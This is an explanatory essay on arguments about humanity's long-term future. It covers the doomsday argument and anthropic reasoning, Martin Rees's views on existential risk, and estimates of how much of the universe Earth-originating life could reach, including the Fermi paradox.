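The two shifts cancel exactly, whatever the totals are.

Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, uses a prison with one block of two cells and another of six to explain the disagreement. A prisoner who learns only that he is in cell 2 should think the two blocks equally likely, because each has one cell 2. But if a warden picks a block at random, then a random prisoner from it, and he comes from cell 2, the odds are 3 to 1 that he comes from the small block. Garisto argues that the doomsday argument treats us as if a warden had picked us this way, and finds the assumptions this requires somewhat unreasonable.

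In the prison, though, both blocks exist, whereas humanity will have only one future. Olum notes that both sides agree about cases where all the people are real, but disagree about whether to treat merely possible people the same way. He imagines that God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails. To ignore the extra people, you must assume that you would have existed either way. But if the coin lands tails, at most ten of the thousand people can be right about that.

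Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher is an objection to self-indication. Physicists have two equally plausible theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. When they plan an experiment to decide between them, the philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Olum accepts this if the theories start out equal, but suggests that a theory may deserve a lower starting probability the bigger the universe it proposes. In the same way, a stranger who offers \$10 million tomorrow in return for \$1 today is less believable than one who offers \$10. This defence can't apply the same discount to humanity's future population without bringing back the doomsday shift.

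*Is Many Likelier than Few?* (2001) finds the arguments for self-indication flawed or inconclusive, and concludes that anyone who rejects the doomsday argument needs another reason for doing so. Neal (2006) offers one in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He asks how likely it is that somebody, somewhere, has exactly your memories. People born a million years from now will not have them, so their number doesn't affect this probability, and there is no shift towards an early doomsday. But the method still strongly favours theories in which planets like ours are common, so it faces its own version of the presumptuous philosopher objection.

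### Whether posthumans count

Self-sampling requires deciding who counts as "observers like you", which philosophers call the reference-class problem. In another of Olum's examples, God flips a fair coin and creates ten humans if it lands heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You find that you are human. If chimpanzees count as observers like you, the probability of heads is 99 per cent. If they don't, it is 50 per cent. Your answer therefore depends on what chimpanzees' minds are like, which is odd because you already know you aren't a chimpanzee.

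What the doomsday argument implies for the future of intelligent life depends on whether posthumans count. If they don't, the argument shows only that not many more people like us will be born. Our successors could still fill the galaxy, and the "doomsday" might be the change into posthumans that premise 2 describes. If posthumans do count, our early position is evidence against a large posthuman population. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* allows that radically different superhumans might not count, but calls it "strangely parochial" to exclude future people merely because they come later.

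Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the problem is only apparent. The same person can reason about *Homo sapiens* or about the whole genus *Homo*, and in each case the likelihood of a hypothesis is proportional to 1/N, where N is the total number in that group. The set of observers only has to be at least as large as the group being reasoned about. On this view, anyone asking about the combined number of humans and posthumans has to include both. Brewer and colleagues call the effect of the 1/N factor mild, since good evidence can outweigh it. But it still favors a total of 200 billion over 200 trillion by a factor of 1,000, as in Leslie's version.

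Even if posthumans count, a long future could contain few of them. Bernal imagined minds that joined together and never died. A few such minds could last for billions of years without adding much to the number of observers. A supporter of the argument could respond by counting moments of experience instead of individuals.

### An infinite universe

Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, question the assumption that there is only one civilisation like ours. According to the theory of inflation, the early universe expanded extremely fast, and in nearly all versions of the theory space is infinite. Quantum mechanics allows only a finite number of different histories in any finite region, so if space is infinite, every possible history happens infinitely many times. Some civilisations exactly like ours will die out next century, and others will spread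 across their galaxies.

If all these people are real, even someone who rejects self-indication should accept that an observer is more likely to belong to a long-lived civilisation, because it contains more people. As before, this cancels the effect of our early position. The chance that our own civilisation will be short-lived is then the proportion of such civilisations that are short-lived.

But our early position is also evidence about that proportion. Suppose that on one theory every civilisation has 200 billion people, while on a second theory half of them have 200 trillion instead. The average population on the second theory is about 100 trillion, so the share of all observers who are as early as us is 500 times smaller. Our position therefore favours the first, gloomier theory by 500 to 1. Knobe and colleagues call this "universal doomsday".

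This is little comfort, since whatever usually destroys civilisations might well destroy ours, but it changes which dangers should worry us more. The argument gives us reason to suspect that planetary systems like ours generally contain more asteroids than astronomers think, but not that a particular asteroid is heading for the Earth, since that would be local bad luck. It also gives us reason to suspect that most civilisations discover some lethal technology. Knobe and colleagues leave self-indication aside because it is controversial, but accepting it would cancel the universal doomsday argument too.

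### A barrier ahead

Accepting self-indication may lead to a different kind of doomsday argument. The economist Robin Hanson uses "great filter" to mean whatever makes it so rare for dead matter to give rise to a civilisation that spreads through space. The filter might be behind us, if life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us. In *SIA doomsday: the filter is ahead*, Grace (2010) argues that self-indication favours the second possibility. She imagines three equally likely worlds, each with three planets where life can pass through three stages. Our civilisation is at the middle stage. In each world, the filter stops life on two of the planets.

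| Where the filter is | Planets reaching the early, middle and last stages | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Before the early stage | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Between the early and middle stages | 3, 1, 1 | 5 |
| Between the middle and last stages | 3, 3, 1 | 7 |

Self-indication first weights the worlds by their totals, 3 : 5 : 7. Knowing that we are at the middle stage changes the odds to 1 : 1 : 3, which raises the probability that the filter is ahead from a third to 60 per cent. With a realistic number of planets, the probability would be close to 1. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace adds that self-sampling and Neal's method also make large barriers ahead more likely, though with self-sampling the result depends on who counts as an observer.

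*SIA won't doom you* objects that the model leaves out time, although we know roughly how old the galaxy is. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* replies that advanced civilisations may simulate vast numbers of people who believe they live at our stage, in which case self-indication would favour worlds where many civilisations get past the filter. A filter ahead of us also need not kill anyone. If travel between stars is too hard, premise 2 fails for other stars, but humanity could still have a long future in the Solar System.

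### The dispute since 2020

Recent defenders of a long future have focused on chance. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, starts from the principle that people should normally match their confidence to the known chances, so anyone who knows a coin is fair should be 50 per cent confident of heads. He adapts this principle for people who know their own place in the world, and the adapted version removes the doomsday shift. He prefers this approach to self-indication. A principle about chance need not support the presumptuous philosopher, because no chance event decided which theory of the universe is true.

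*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* tests the same intuition with a bomb that will destroy the world only if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47. Suppose 200 billion people will ever live if the bomb goes off and 200 trillion if it doesn't. Doomsday reasoning then raises the probability of an explosion from 2 to about 95 per cent. The paper argues that only self-indication avoids such results, and that the presumptuous philosopher is not a convincing objection to it. The first claim seems too strong, because Thomas's principle also leaves the probability at 2 per cent.

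Brewer and colleagues still defend the 1/N factor. *The Noonday Argument* (2023) objects that penalising theories for the number of observers they contain leads to solipsism, the belief that you are the only conscious being. Brewer and colleagues accept that their method weakly favours solipsism, but do not think this refutes the method.

Philosophers have not settled the matter, and that limits how much the argument can lower the probability of a long future. Take someone who gives doomsday reasoning a 50 per cent chance of being right and otherwise keeps the original 95 per cent for the larger total. Averaging the two answers gives

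0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48.

The probability of the larger future falls by half, whereas fully accepting the argument would divide it by about fifty. In the earlier expected-value calculation, the long future outweighed the short one by a thousand to one, so halving its probability would barely change the result.

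## Martin Rees's case that this century could start or end posthuman life

The doomsday argument leaves a long future possible, so it matters whether premise 3 is right that events this century could start that future or prevent it. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025, has defended this premise since 2002, though he admits that he is no expert on many of the dangers he writes about. His conclusion has hardly changed, but he now expects less of human spaceflight before 2100.

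In *The science of eternity*, Rees reasons roughly as follows.

1. The Sun has billions of years left and the universe far more, so most of the time available to life is still to come.
2. Humans are therefore unlikely to be the end point of evolution.
3. Change by design can go much faster than natural selection, so our successors could differ greatly from us quite soon.
4. Self-sustaining settlements away from the Earth, which might exist by 2100, would put life's future beyond the reach of any disaster on this planet.
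5. Modern technology also makes new weapons and accidents possible, and these may come first.

The first two steps would have been just as true in the Middle Ages. The other three depend on technology that no earlier century had, so Rees avoids the weakness in Parfit's asteroid example. In an interview excerpted by CSER, the Cambridge research centre he co-founded, Rees says he is not too worried about asteroids because an impact is so unlikely. In his preface to *The Era of Global Risk*, he writes that the Earth has existed for 45 million centuries and this is the first in which one species can determine the future of the whole biosphere. But people in 2200 will presumably have that power too, so it doesn't follow that the biosphere's future will be decided this century.

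Rees adds that if the universe already teems with life, nothing that happens on Earth would make much difference to life's long-term future. Our extinction could leave the rest of time without intelligent life only if intelligence is extremely rare. He still holds this view. *Martin Rees* (Fox, November 2026) reports him as saying that the path from simple organisms to technology may have required a series of unlikely events. He thinks astronomers could find evidence of simple life within 10 or 20 years, but microbes on another planet would not lower the stakes, because they might never evolve into anything that could replace us.

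### Why settlers would change first

Rees expects the first posthumans to live away from Earth. In *Curtains For Us All?* (2017), he argued that people on Earth are well adapted to their surroundings and will probably want to regulate genetic modification and the merging of bodies with machines. Settlers on Mars would be badly adapted to theirs and out of regulators' reach, so they would have a stronger motive to alter themselves and their children and more freedom to do it.

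He imagines the settlers as a few adventurers, some with one-way tickets. The space shuttle failed twice in 135 launches, and each failure was a national trauma for the United States, although many test pilots would accept that risk. He thinks private companies will send people to Mars more cheaply than NASA could, because they can take volunteers who accept the danger.

In *On the Future* (2018), a Carnegie Council interview about his book, Rees said that designed change could produce a posthuman species within centuries or even decades. Scientists would need to know which combinations of genes produce a desired quality and be able to build a genome to match, and he was sure they would manage both by 2050 or a little later. He sounded more doubtful in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article he wrote with Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, which calls the genetic enhancement of humans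 a remote prospect. Traits such as intelligence depend on thousands of genes with tiny effects, and altering them might also raise the risk of cancer or epilepsy.

Partly for this reason, Rees expects the settlers' descendants to be electronic. Machines need no air and may prefer to live without gravity, so they would have no reason to stay on a planet. They could also be nearly immortal, so a voyage of millions of years to another star would not deter them. His 2017 talk adds an argument from timing. The Earth had four billion years without technology, and organic creatures may control technology for only a few thousand years before machines take over for billions. If organic creatures control it for 5,000 years and machines for five billion, the organic share will be about one millionth of the total. That fraction would barely change if machines took over 500 years later than Rees expects.

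The argument from timing assumes that machines will take over and then last. Rees overstates the evidence when he calls the direction of travel "pretty well agreed". His reason for expecting posthuman life to start on Mars is also weaker for electronic minds than for altered bodies, because companies on Earth already have strong commercial reasons to build electronic minds.

Rees has given different answers about how much of this will happen this century. In 2018 he told the Carnegie Council that the changes lay beyond this century, and that he hoped a few individuals would be living on Mars by 2100. The New Statesman (2022) quotes him on a "transition from flesh and blood towards electronic entities" and places it in this century. His lecture *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond* (Rees, 2019) fits best with the rest of his work. In it he says that humans could "jump-start" the transition this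 century, while the pioneers might take a few centuries to become a new species.

### The odds Rees gave in 2003

In the book published in Britain as *Our Final Century* and in the United States as *Our Final Hour*, Rees put the odds at "no better than 50-50" that "our present civilisation on earth" would survive to 2100. This is his best-known figure, and many people misreport it as the odds that humanity will survive. The diplomat Crispin Tickell quoted the sentence in his review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, and said he had more faith in human ingenuity. His listing of the book gives its subtitle as "The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", which refers to humanity rather than civilisation. Yetman (2026), in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, still presents the figure as even odds that humanity will survive the century.

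Rees corrected this reading in *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision about the book. He meant a 50 per cent chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and thought it unlikely that everyone would die. He took the same view fifteen years later in Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, where he calls the extinction of our species "most unlikely" but says we will be lucky to avoid major setbacks. He does not seem to have published a probability for extinction.

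Rees expects setbacks because dangerous technology is spreading to individuals. Building a nuclear weapon takes large special-purpose facilities that inspectors can look for, but someone could alter a virus in an ordinary laboratory. Governments and most terrorists are unlikely to release an uncontrollable disease because it would defeat their own aims. Rees most fears a fanatic who believes that there are too many humans and does not care which of them die.

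A small calculation shows why numbers matter here. Suppose a million people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, on purpose or by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63,

or 63 per cent a year. If the catastrophe were extinction, humanity would be very unlikely to last a decade.

Rees thought, in a newspaper summary of his 2003 book, that the world might never reach the point where ordinary people could destroy it, just as nobody can build a very high house of cards. Long before then, millions of people would be able to match the worst terrorist attacks of the time. Repeated, unpreventable attacks might then wear society down until it fell back to a lower level of technology. This explains how he can expect disasters and still think extinction unlikely, but it is a guess about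 timing. It fails if some technology passes quickly from harmless to lethal, without a long period of smaller disasters.

More recently, he told the podcast Keen On America that a catastrophe in the next 10 or 20 years is perhaps likelier than it has ever been. He fears engineered diseases and the failure of electricity and internet networks more than a takeover by AI. In the 2026 interview he asked whether we would "snuff ourselves out by misadventures" in the next hundred years, before posthumans can appear. His term "existential risk" can be broader than it sounds. In notes to an interview by Runciman and Carr, in *Talking Politics Guide to ... Existential Risk*, it covers any severe setback to civilisation that spreads around the world, permanent or not.

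### The bet with Steven Pinker

On the website Long Bets, Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would lead to a disaster with at least a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. According to the blogger and musician Ostertag, casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead. Pinker bet against him in 2017, with \$400 at stake for charity.

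Pinker had written two books about long-term declines in violence, poverty and disease. He accepted that catastrophes are more common than a bell curve would suggest, but argued that any specific kind of disaster that has never happened before is unlikely. He also argued that few people want senseless destruction, and only a small fraction of them have the skill and discipline to engineer a virus. Rees replied that steady improvement can hide a growing risk. In finance, a sudden loss can wipe out many years of small gains, and he thinks the same is true of biotechnology.

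Covid-19 killed more than enough people to meet the bet's terms. But Rees had worded the prediction to exclude natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet ended in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed to wait for better evidence.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a test, which the science writer Matt Ridley describes. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. They took the test from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The question resolved as "No" on 2 January 2025, so Pinker won.

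By then neither man thought the result matched the evidence. Rees told Ridley that the odds had shifted towards a laboratory origin, and Pinker put its probability at 0.6. In *Betting men*, a letter to the Spectator, Pinker (2024) explained that a bet needs a fixed test and a deadline, and agreed that winning did not resolve the scientific question. Three weeks after the deadline, the CIA concluded with low confidence that the virus most likely came from a laboratory, which supported Rees's side of the bet (Klepper, 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). The CIA is not a health agency, so its view would not have counted even if it had come in time. The fact-checkers at Science Feedback consider the origin uncertain, but report that published biological studies lean towards an animal source (*Beware of misleading headlines in the Daily Mail and elsewhere*).

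Even if Rees had won, that would have only weakly supported his larger argument. A million casualties is about one person in 8,000, and a pandemic that killed many times that number did not destroy civilisation.

### Settlements as insurance

In step 4, a settlement serves as insurance for life's future. In 2002 Rees called this the best reason to give priority to human spaceflight. He said that once settlements could look after themselves, life would have "tunnelled through" its most dangerous period. He also suggested a cheaper alternative: storing the human blueprint in a durable memory and launching it into space. That would help only if someone or something later found it and could rebuild people from it.

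A settlement on Mars would protect against some dangers better than others. Quarantine could work well against an engineered disease, which would have to stay hidden for a voyage of more than six months. A nuclear war on the Earth would not reach Mars directly, though it would cut off supplies. Rees's 2002 essay also discusses particle accelerators. Some people feared that collisions at the Brookhaven laboratory in the United States might create "strange matter", which would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Settlers on Mars would survive that. Others feared that the collisions could trigger vacuum decay, creating a bubble that would expand at nearly the speed of light and reach Mars within about 22 minutes. Rees found both fears unconvincing, because natural cosmic rays have collided at far higher energies for billions of years without causing either disaster.

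Insurance of this kind works best when the two places face separate dangers. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills everyone on the Earth, and a settlement cut off by it would have a 20 per cent chance of dying out. The chance of losing both is then

0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002,

so the settlement removes four fifths of the risk. If half of the danger to the Earth would also destroy the settlement, the chance becomes

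0.005 + 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.006,

and the settlement removes only two fifths.

Rees's description of the settlers suggests that they would share some of our dangers. They would be unusually willing to take risks, live in sealed habitats, and use the techniques that he wants governments to restrict on Earth. He often says that whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere. If so, the same applies on Mars, where one mistake with a virus could kill every settler.

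A settlement would also have to survive without help, and it is doubtful that one could by 2100. Rees points out that nowhere else in the solar system is as comfortable as Antarctica or the top of Everest. People have lived at the South Pole continuously since the 1950s, and although they can breathe the air there, they still depend on supplies from elsewhere. A Martian settlement would have to make its own air, food, medicines and spare parts, and raise enough children to replace its dead. Robots might do much of the work, and Rees expects them to be building large structures in space in the second half of the century. Even so, the few adventurers he now hopes to see on Mars by 2100 would fall far short of the self-sustaining communities he imagined in 2002. People who wanted a refuge sooner could build a sealed one on Earth, where there would still be air and water after a nuclear war.

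His views on funding have changed too. In 2018 he said that if he were American he would not support NASA's human spaceflight, and in UK Parliament's *Astronomer Royal Lord Rees of Ludlow* (2024) he said the case for sending people was weakening as robots improved. He still supports private ventures. But if a settlement could secure billions of years of life, it would be strange to leave it to billionaire-funded thrill-seekers. Either Rees now thinks a settlement is worth less as insurance than he did in 2002, or he is confident that private companies will build one anyway.

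### Whether a setback would foreclose anything

The 50-50 odds concern setbacks, but this century could end posthuman life only if the loss were permanent. In *Our final hour*, Rees (2003) connects the two with an analogy. He writes that if something had clobbered the first sea creatures to crawl onto land, it would have jeopardised the evolution of all land animals. But several groups of animals moved onto land independently and at different times, so losing the first might only have delayed the process, as long as the sea was still full of life.

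Survivors of a collapse would be in a similar position, with about a billion years before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Suppose each civilisation takes 10,000 years to rise and fall and has only a 10 per cent chance of founding a lasting settlement before it collapses. After 50 attempts, or half a million years, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995.

Rees himself seems to expect a less drastic outcome. In a clip from the Academy of Achievement, he says it is more plausible that people on Earth will carry on, with some setbacks, while life spreads elsewhere.

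A setback could still be permanent. The 2019 lecture warns of an "anarchic and depleted planet". If the easily mined fuels and metals were gone, survivors might never industrialise again. The attempts in the sum above would then not be independent, because the same shortage would stop them all. Governments might also respond to a disaster by monitoring everyone with access to a laboratory, and controls strict enough to prevent the next attack might be hard to remove.

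The chance that this century forecloses the long future is therefore

P(extinction) + P(setback) × q,

where q is the chance that a setback turns out to be permanent. Taking Rees's 50 per cent for a setback, and ignoring extinction because he thinks it unlikely, a q of 2 per cent gives 1 per cent, and a q of one in 10,000 gives one in 20,000. Rees has defended the 50 per cent at length but has never offered an estimate of q.

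## How much of the universe life from Earth could reach and use

If a setback this century did prove permanent, the size of the loss would depend on how far life from Earth could otherwise have spread. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost for each century that nobody settles the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars.

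His lower estimate covers biological people. If ten billion of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold

10¹³ × 10¹⁰ = 10²³ people

at any one time. If each lives for about a century, a century's delay costs 10²³ lives. There are about 3 × 10⁹ seconds in a century, so that is some thirty trillion lives a second.

The higher estimate is for minds that run on computers. Bostrom assumed that engineers could surround each star with machines performing 10⁴² operations a second, that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁷, and that simulating a person's surroundings adds little to the cost. The supercluster could then run

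10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds,

which makes 10³⁸ lives a century. This estimate also needs a computer running the right program to have experiences, which the lower one does not.

Both estimates assume that every star is usable, that the lives would be worth living and that no other civilisation has settled the stars first. Bostrom limited his estimate to the supercluster partly because, with a larger region, we can be less sure that no other civilisation will have settled much of it before we arrive. Whether it is a loss when possible people never exist is a separate moral question.

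### Safety and speed

These figures look like an argument for hurrying, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Let p be the probability that settlement eventually happens, T the number of years it would last and v the value of each year. The expected value is then p × T × v. A delay of d years costs p × d × v, while raising p by one percentage point gains 0.01 × T × v. The two are equal when

d = 0.01 × T / p.

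Galaxies last for billions of years. Even if a civilization could use them for only one billion, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The value of each year cancels out of this comparison, so the result holds whether the supercluster could support 10²³ people, 10³⁸ or some other number.

This calculation assumes that delay wastes only time, which may be wrong. If humanity faces a 1-in-10,000 risk of extinction every year until it has spread through space, waiting a century would add about one percentage point to the total risk. By Bostrom's exchange rate, that is as bad as wasting 10 million years. His argument supports whatever makes eventual settlement more likely, which could sometimes mean moving faster. He also accepts that people who care only about those who will exist whatever we choose have more reason to want speed, because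 anyone alive today would need life-extending technology soon to see any of this future.

### The affectable universe

The supercluster is a tiny part of what physics allows us to reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) defines the "affectable universe" as everything a signal or traveller leaving Earth now could ever reach at up to the speed of light. This region has an edge if dark energy is constant.

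It helps to picture a map that shows the galaxies where they are today. With distances eventually doubling every 12 billion years, a ray of light covers less and less of the map as time goes on. If expansion already followed that rule exactly, the ray would cross 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, and so on for ever:

8.7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) ≈ 17 billion light years.

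Ord's full calculation puts the farthest we could affect at 16.5 billion light years. With 0.0009 galaxies in each cube a million light years across, a sphere of that radius contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. These galaxies contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Astronomers can see places that are now 46.4 billion light years away, so the part we can affect is (16.5/46.4)³, or less than 5 per cent, of the volume we can observe.

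On the map, the edge moves inward by one light year every year. The volume therefore shrinks each year by

3 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1 part in 5 billion,

or about three galaxies. Ord sees little reason to rush. A year's delay would pay for itself if it raised the chance of success by one part in five billion, or made the ships faster by the same proportion. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, and it would take 50 million years to lose 1 per cent. A billion years would lose about a fifth. After some 150 billion years only the Local Group would remain, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity binds together with ours. None of this makes the present century special, because a start in the year 3000 or 30,000 would reach almost exactly the same galaxies.

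Settlers could report back to Earth from only about 2 billion of the galaxies they could reach, those within half the maximum distance. Ord warns that the values of settlers who went farther might drift so much over the time involved that we could hardly call them the same civilisation.

How much anyone could use is much less certain. Dark matter and thin gas between the galaxies make up 98 per cent of all matter, and both may be unusable. Stars give off less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. If future engineers could exploit that process, the same matter could yield more than fifty times as much energy as the starlight that Bostrom saw as wasted.

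A patient civilisation might even prefer to wait before using its fuel. In 500 billion years the background radiation will be a trillion times colder than now, so by Landauer's rule the same fuel could support up to a trillion times as much computing. Ord treats this as an upper bound, since hardware might not work at such temperatures, and notes that other researchers have questioned the strategy. But if the argument is even roughly right, securing the fuel is what matters, and waiting a few million years to use it would make almost no difference.

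### Taking Mercury apart

Ord's limits come from physics and don't show that anyone could build the ships. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) tried to show that building them would take fairly few resources. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task they can perform. They therefore expected artificial intelligence and self-copying machines within the next few thousand years.

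The first job is to collect energy. They propose a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors around the Sun, made from the planet Mercury. It would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Sunlight there delivers about 9 billion watts to that area, and a third of it becomes useful power. A tenth of that power goes into throwing rock off the planet, at 9 million joules a kilogram, which lifts

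3 × 10⁹ × 0.1 / (9 × 10⁶) ≈ 33 kilograms a second.

That is about 5 million tonnes in five years. If half can be made into collectors weighing 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the original square kilometre of collectors yields enough material for about 670 more. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years to process the material and put it into orbit, after which the new collectors power the next round. Six rounds are enough to surround the Sun. In their simulation, the whole planet is dismantled in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

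The speed comes from compounding, so the details matter less than one might expect. If each round multiplied the area by only ten, the job would take 17 rounds, or 85 years. But the plan depends on machines doing all the work, including their own repairs, and on finding a way to cool Mercury's core while taking it apart.

The swarm then powers the launch of self-copying probes, each with a payload of 30 grams, including its computer and arms. Armstrong and Sandberg defend so small a payload by pointing to the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into an oak that makes more acorns. As a fallback, they use a payload of 500 tonnes, based on a detailed design that Robert Freitas published in 1980.

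Electromagnetic guns would do the accelerating, so the probe needs fuel only for stopping. This is still the hardest part, because fuel for the end of the journey has to come along for the whole of it. If u is the effective exhaust speed as a fraction of the speed of light, then

mass at launch / mass on arrival = exp(artanh(v/c) / u).

A nuclear fission rocket has an exhaust velocity, u, of about 0.04 times the speed of light. To stop from half the speed of light, a probe with a 30-gram payload would need a launch mass of about 31 tonnes, about a million times the payload, so faster probes need better fuel.

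| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Rocket for stopping | Mass at launch | Farthest galaxy, in light years | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion | 116 million |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion | 762 million |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion |

"Eternity in Six Hours" proposes sending two probes to each galaxy, or 40 at the highest speed, at which a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit as hard as a grenade. Fusion, the launch option that needs the most energy, would use the solar-collector swarm's entire output for six hours, or for 11,400 years with the 500-tonne payload. A probe that arrived would land on an asteroid or planet, build a swarm of its own and send copies to the other stars in that galaxy.

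Even at 99 per cent of light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg reach only about a fifth as many galaxies as Ord's 20 billion. Part of the gap is distance, since their probes coast and the expansion of space gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. If their density of galaxies filled Ord's whole sphere, the count would be

4.13 billion × (16.5/13.3)³ ≈ 8 billion.

The rest of the gap arises because they counted only bright galaxies, while Ord used a newer, higher estimate of galaxy density. A count of 8 billion is therefore compatible with Ord's physics. Coasting matters more for slow probes. By Ord's rule, a ship that kept refuelling to hold half of light speed would travel half as far as light and reach an eighth of the galaxies, or 2.5 billion instead of 116 million.

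Armstrong and Sandberg think their assumptions about rockets and dust are the most vulnerable, and changing either can greatly alter the results. If the fission rocket were half as efficient, the 31 tonnes would become nearly 10,000 tonnes. The number of probes needed for each galaxy grows exponentially with the density of dust. Reaching each of the farthest galaxies at 99 per cent of light speed takes about 31 probes, but with ten times as much dust it would take 31¹⁰, or nearly 10¹⁵.

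Probes would also have to survive very long trips. Light would take 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies in the affectable universe, so a probe flying directly to a distant one would have to start working again after more than twice the present age of the universe. Shorter hops between neighbouring galaxies would be easier but still difficult, because each would take millions of years.

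### Whether anyone else is there

If spreading takes so few resources, other civilisations should have done it already. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950, "Where are they?" Armstrong and Sandberg made the question harder to answer by including other galaxies. Probes launched five billion years ago at 99 per cent of light speed could have reached us by now from 388 million galaxies.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the puzzle comes largely from a mistake about averages. Scientists usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the fraction of suitable planets where life begins and the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts. Most people put in a single best guess for each factor. Suppose you think the galaxy is equally likely to have 200 civilisations or none. Your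 average is 100, which makes an empty galaxy seem very unlikely, even though you think there is a one in two chance of it.

Their own example uses nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the chance of a civilisation at any one star is 10⁻⁹. With 100 billion stars, we should expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is

e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

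When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew all nine factors at random from their ranges, the galaxy came out empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few small factors are enough to make the product tiny.

The real uncertainty is much wider than this, especially about how life begins. If life needs a long molecule to form by chance, the expected wait grows exponentially with the molecule's length, so even modest uncertainty about the length makes the rate enormously uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues gave the rate a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. Their model produced an average of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, but also a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for the fact that we have detected no other civilisations raises these chances to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy,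 and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe.

The low figures use only searches for signals from nearby stars. The high ones depend on the assumption that a civilisation able to settle the galaxy would have reached us and that we would have noticed. The spread of 50 powers of ten is also a judgement. When the same researchers instead combined estimates published by other scientists, the chance of being alone in the observable universe, before considering the silence, was 10 per cent rather than 38. Their method also leaves out self-indication, which would favour a more crowded universe. The percentages are therefore uncertain, but the lesson about averages still holds.

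Their result also bears on whether the great filter is behind us or ahead. Because we know far less about how often life starts than about how long civilisations last, the silence cuts the median estimate of the former by up to 37 powers of ten, but the median estimate of the latter by only about half. The silence is therefore weak evidence that we are about to destroy ourselves, unless one accepts the self-indication assumption and Grace's argument from it that the filter is ahead.

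### Neighbours we cannot see yet

Robin Hanson thinks other civilisations are on their way. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) assumes that evolution had to complete several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps by time t is then proportional to tⁿ.

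To estimate n, they use two gaps in the Earth's history. Hard steps that all happen within a fixed period should be about evenly spaced, on average, with similar gaps at the start and end. The period is about 5.4 billion years, life appeared after roughly 0.4 billion, and about 1.1 billion are left. The two gaps give

5.4/0.4 − 1 = 12.5 steps and 5.4/1.1 − 1 = 3.9 steps,

and they settle on 6 as a cautious middle value. With six steps, a planet that lasts twice as long is 2⁶ = 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation. Small stars last up to two thousand times as long as the Sun, so nearly all civilisations should appear in the distant future, and we look strangely early.

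Hanson and colleagues suppose that some civilisations expand fast, visibly change the space they occupy and stop new ones from arising there. This would set a deadline, because anyone who finds an empty sky must have appeared before the space around them filled up. On this account, we don't see these civilisations because they expand at more than half the speed of light, so their frontier would reach us soon after we first saw it. Hanson and colleagues estimate that they already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, that each will end up with between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

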